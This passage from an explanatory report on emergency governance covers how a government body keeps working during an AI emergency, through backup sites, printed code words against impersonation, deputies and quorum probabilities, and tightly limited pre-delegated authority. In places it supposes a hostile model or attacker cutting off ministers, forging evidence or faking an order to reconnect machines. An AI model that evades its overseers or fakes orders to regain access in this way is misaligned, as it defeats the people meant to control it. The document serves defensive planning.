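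A separate network, such as emergency radio or satellite phones, avoids congestion on the public network. It also needs to be independent of the public network's power supply and cables, which a radio network may share. Satellite phones need a view of the sky, so they don't work in a basement crisis centre without an outside aerial.

Members need a backup site in case their building becomes unusable. The emergency centre near Fukushima Daiichi had dedicated lines, video links and a satellite connection, and the plans named a replacement site in another city, according to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. But the centre was only about 5 km from the plant. Staff had to leave it on 15 March as radiation rose, and they went to the prefectural government's offices instead of the named replacement. For an AI emergency, the backup site's distance matters less than having a different power supply, a different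 internet provider and computers that the main site's administrators cannot control remotely.

The FBI (2025) advises families to agree on a secret word for checking each other's identities. A government needs something stronger, because anyone listening to a compromised phone would learn the word the first time someone said it. Members could meet in person before any emergency and exchange printed lists of numbered code words. The person receiving an order would ask for, say, number 14, and both would then cross it out.

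A member could also hang up and call back on a number from a paper list, which would have exposed the Singapore scam in minutes. Calling back does not help if the attacker controls the phone. For irreversible orders, such as deleting a model's weights, the safest course is for members to meet in person or send a signed order with someone the recipient knows.

### Deputies and the quorum

A body's quorum, the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid, prevents two people from deciding for everyone. It can also prevent any decision at all. Suppose a body has seven members, needs five, and can reach each member 70% of the time. The chance of reaching at least five is:

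21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ ≈ 65%

The body would therefore fail to meet about one time in three. Now give each member one deputy, who is also reachable 70% of the time. A seat is empty only if both are out of reach, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so each seat is filled 91% of the time:

21 × 0.91⁵ × 0.09² + 7 × 0.91⁶ × 0.09 + 0.91⁷ ≈ 98%

This calculation assumes that each person becomes unreachable independently, as when one is on a plane and another is asleep. If everyone uses the same phone network, one failure can cut off everyone, including deputies. In the table, each person is still reachable 70% of the time, and only the reason people are unreachable changes.

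| Why people are out of reach | Quorum without deputies | Quorum with deputies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reasons only | 65% | 98% |
| A shared network is down 20% of the time, and each person has separate problems 12.5% of the rest | 76% | 80% |
| A shared network is down 30% of the time, with no other problems | 70% | 70% |

Deputies add 33 percentage points in the first row, four in the second and nothing in the third. Once the network is the main weakness, a second way of contacting people would help the body more than additional deputies.

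Judging by the Portuguese figures, the choice of network seems to matter a great deal. If seven ministers had all been ordinary Vodafone customers at 7:30 pm, the chance of reaching at least five would have been about 3%. On MEO, it would have been about 91% even when service was at its worst. Both numbers are rough, because ministers in the same building would tend to lose service together. A second phone on another network is not always enough, because Vodafone and NOS share some of their masts and a minister with a phone on each could lose both at once.

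A written plan should name the deputies and the order in which they take charge. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO's president was on a business trip and its chairman was abroad. The company's plan specified only that a vice president or managing director should take over. The vice president in charge of nuclear power left for the plant, so a managing director, Akio Komori, led the response in Tokyo until the president got back at about 9 the next morning. A deputy who may have to take charge should not also be the person the plan sends to the site.

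Having deputies makes impersonation easier, because an impostor can choose from fourteen people to imitate. The Singapore call looked well attended, but the officials on it were fakes. The secretary should therefore count only members whose identity somebody has checked.

### Letting someone act alone

Sometimes even the deputies will be out of reach. A government can still act if it has pre-delegated authority, which means authorising someone in advance to act in that situation. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to consult him. At Fukushima, under TEPCO's plan, the site superintendent, Yoshida, was to take urgent steps even outside his normal authority. On 12 March 2011 a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office told him to stop pumping seawater into a reactor because ministers had not yet approved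 it. Yoshida pretended to agree but kept pumping because the reactor needed the water.

Yoshida could see more than the people giving him instructions. Pre-delegation is much more dangerous when the person holding the authority knows less than everyone else or has false information.

On 11 September, a second group of fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. A Secret Service agent had passed instructions to their commander by phone while on a second phone to a colleague at the White House. The commander told the pilots to fly "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. Bush and Cheney told the commission they had not known about these planes, and it found no evidence that the military's air defence headquarters knew either.

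Shortly before the first Andrews fighter took off, the White House shelter heard that another hijacked plane was only 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again authorised the military to shoot. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter. No pilot over Washington had yet received permission to fire, so the broken chain of command may have protected the helicopter's crew.

An earlier false report had sent the other fighters up. Controllers believed that American 11 was heading for Washington when it had already hit the World Trade Center. Because there were several false reports that morning, a general permission to act would have been a poor substitute for working phones.

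In an AI emergency, an attacker could cut off the ministers and then send the duty official forged evidence. The rules should therefore not treat the ministers' silence as proof of an attack. A reasonable rule might let two duty officials act together if they had failed to reach the chair or the deputies after trying for 20 minutes by at least two routes. They could isolate machines and order the developer to preserve its logs, as long as they had evidence from two independent sources. Their authority would end after six hours or as soon as a quorum met, whichever came first.

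They could not wipe the servers or restrict the hospitals' model. They also could not reconnect anything, because that is the order a thief or a hostile model would gain most from faking. People might die because of these limits if the hospitals' model were doing harm and nobody senior could be found. But the developer, or any automatic measures agreed beforehand, could still pause the model, and acting on a false alarm in a hospital can also kill people.

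### Practising without the usual tools

Most of RAND's Robot Insurgency groups overlooked the threat to their own communications, so a drill should confront members with that threat by taking away their usual tools. One evening, without warning, the organisers would tell members that their phones, email and AI assistants were unusable, then time how long five of them took to assemble using paper lists, radios and a car.

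The organisers should also have someone impersonate a minister on one of the calls. If members followed the impostor's order, the body would know that its checks had failed. If they refused a real minister who had forgotten the code list, it would learn how often the checks might block a genuine order. They could repeat the drill after every change of government, since new ministers have new phone numbers and may never have seen the lists.
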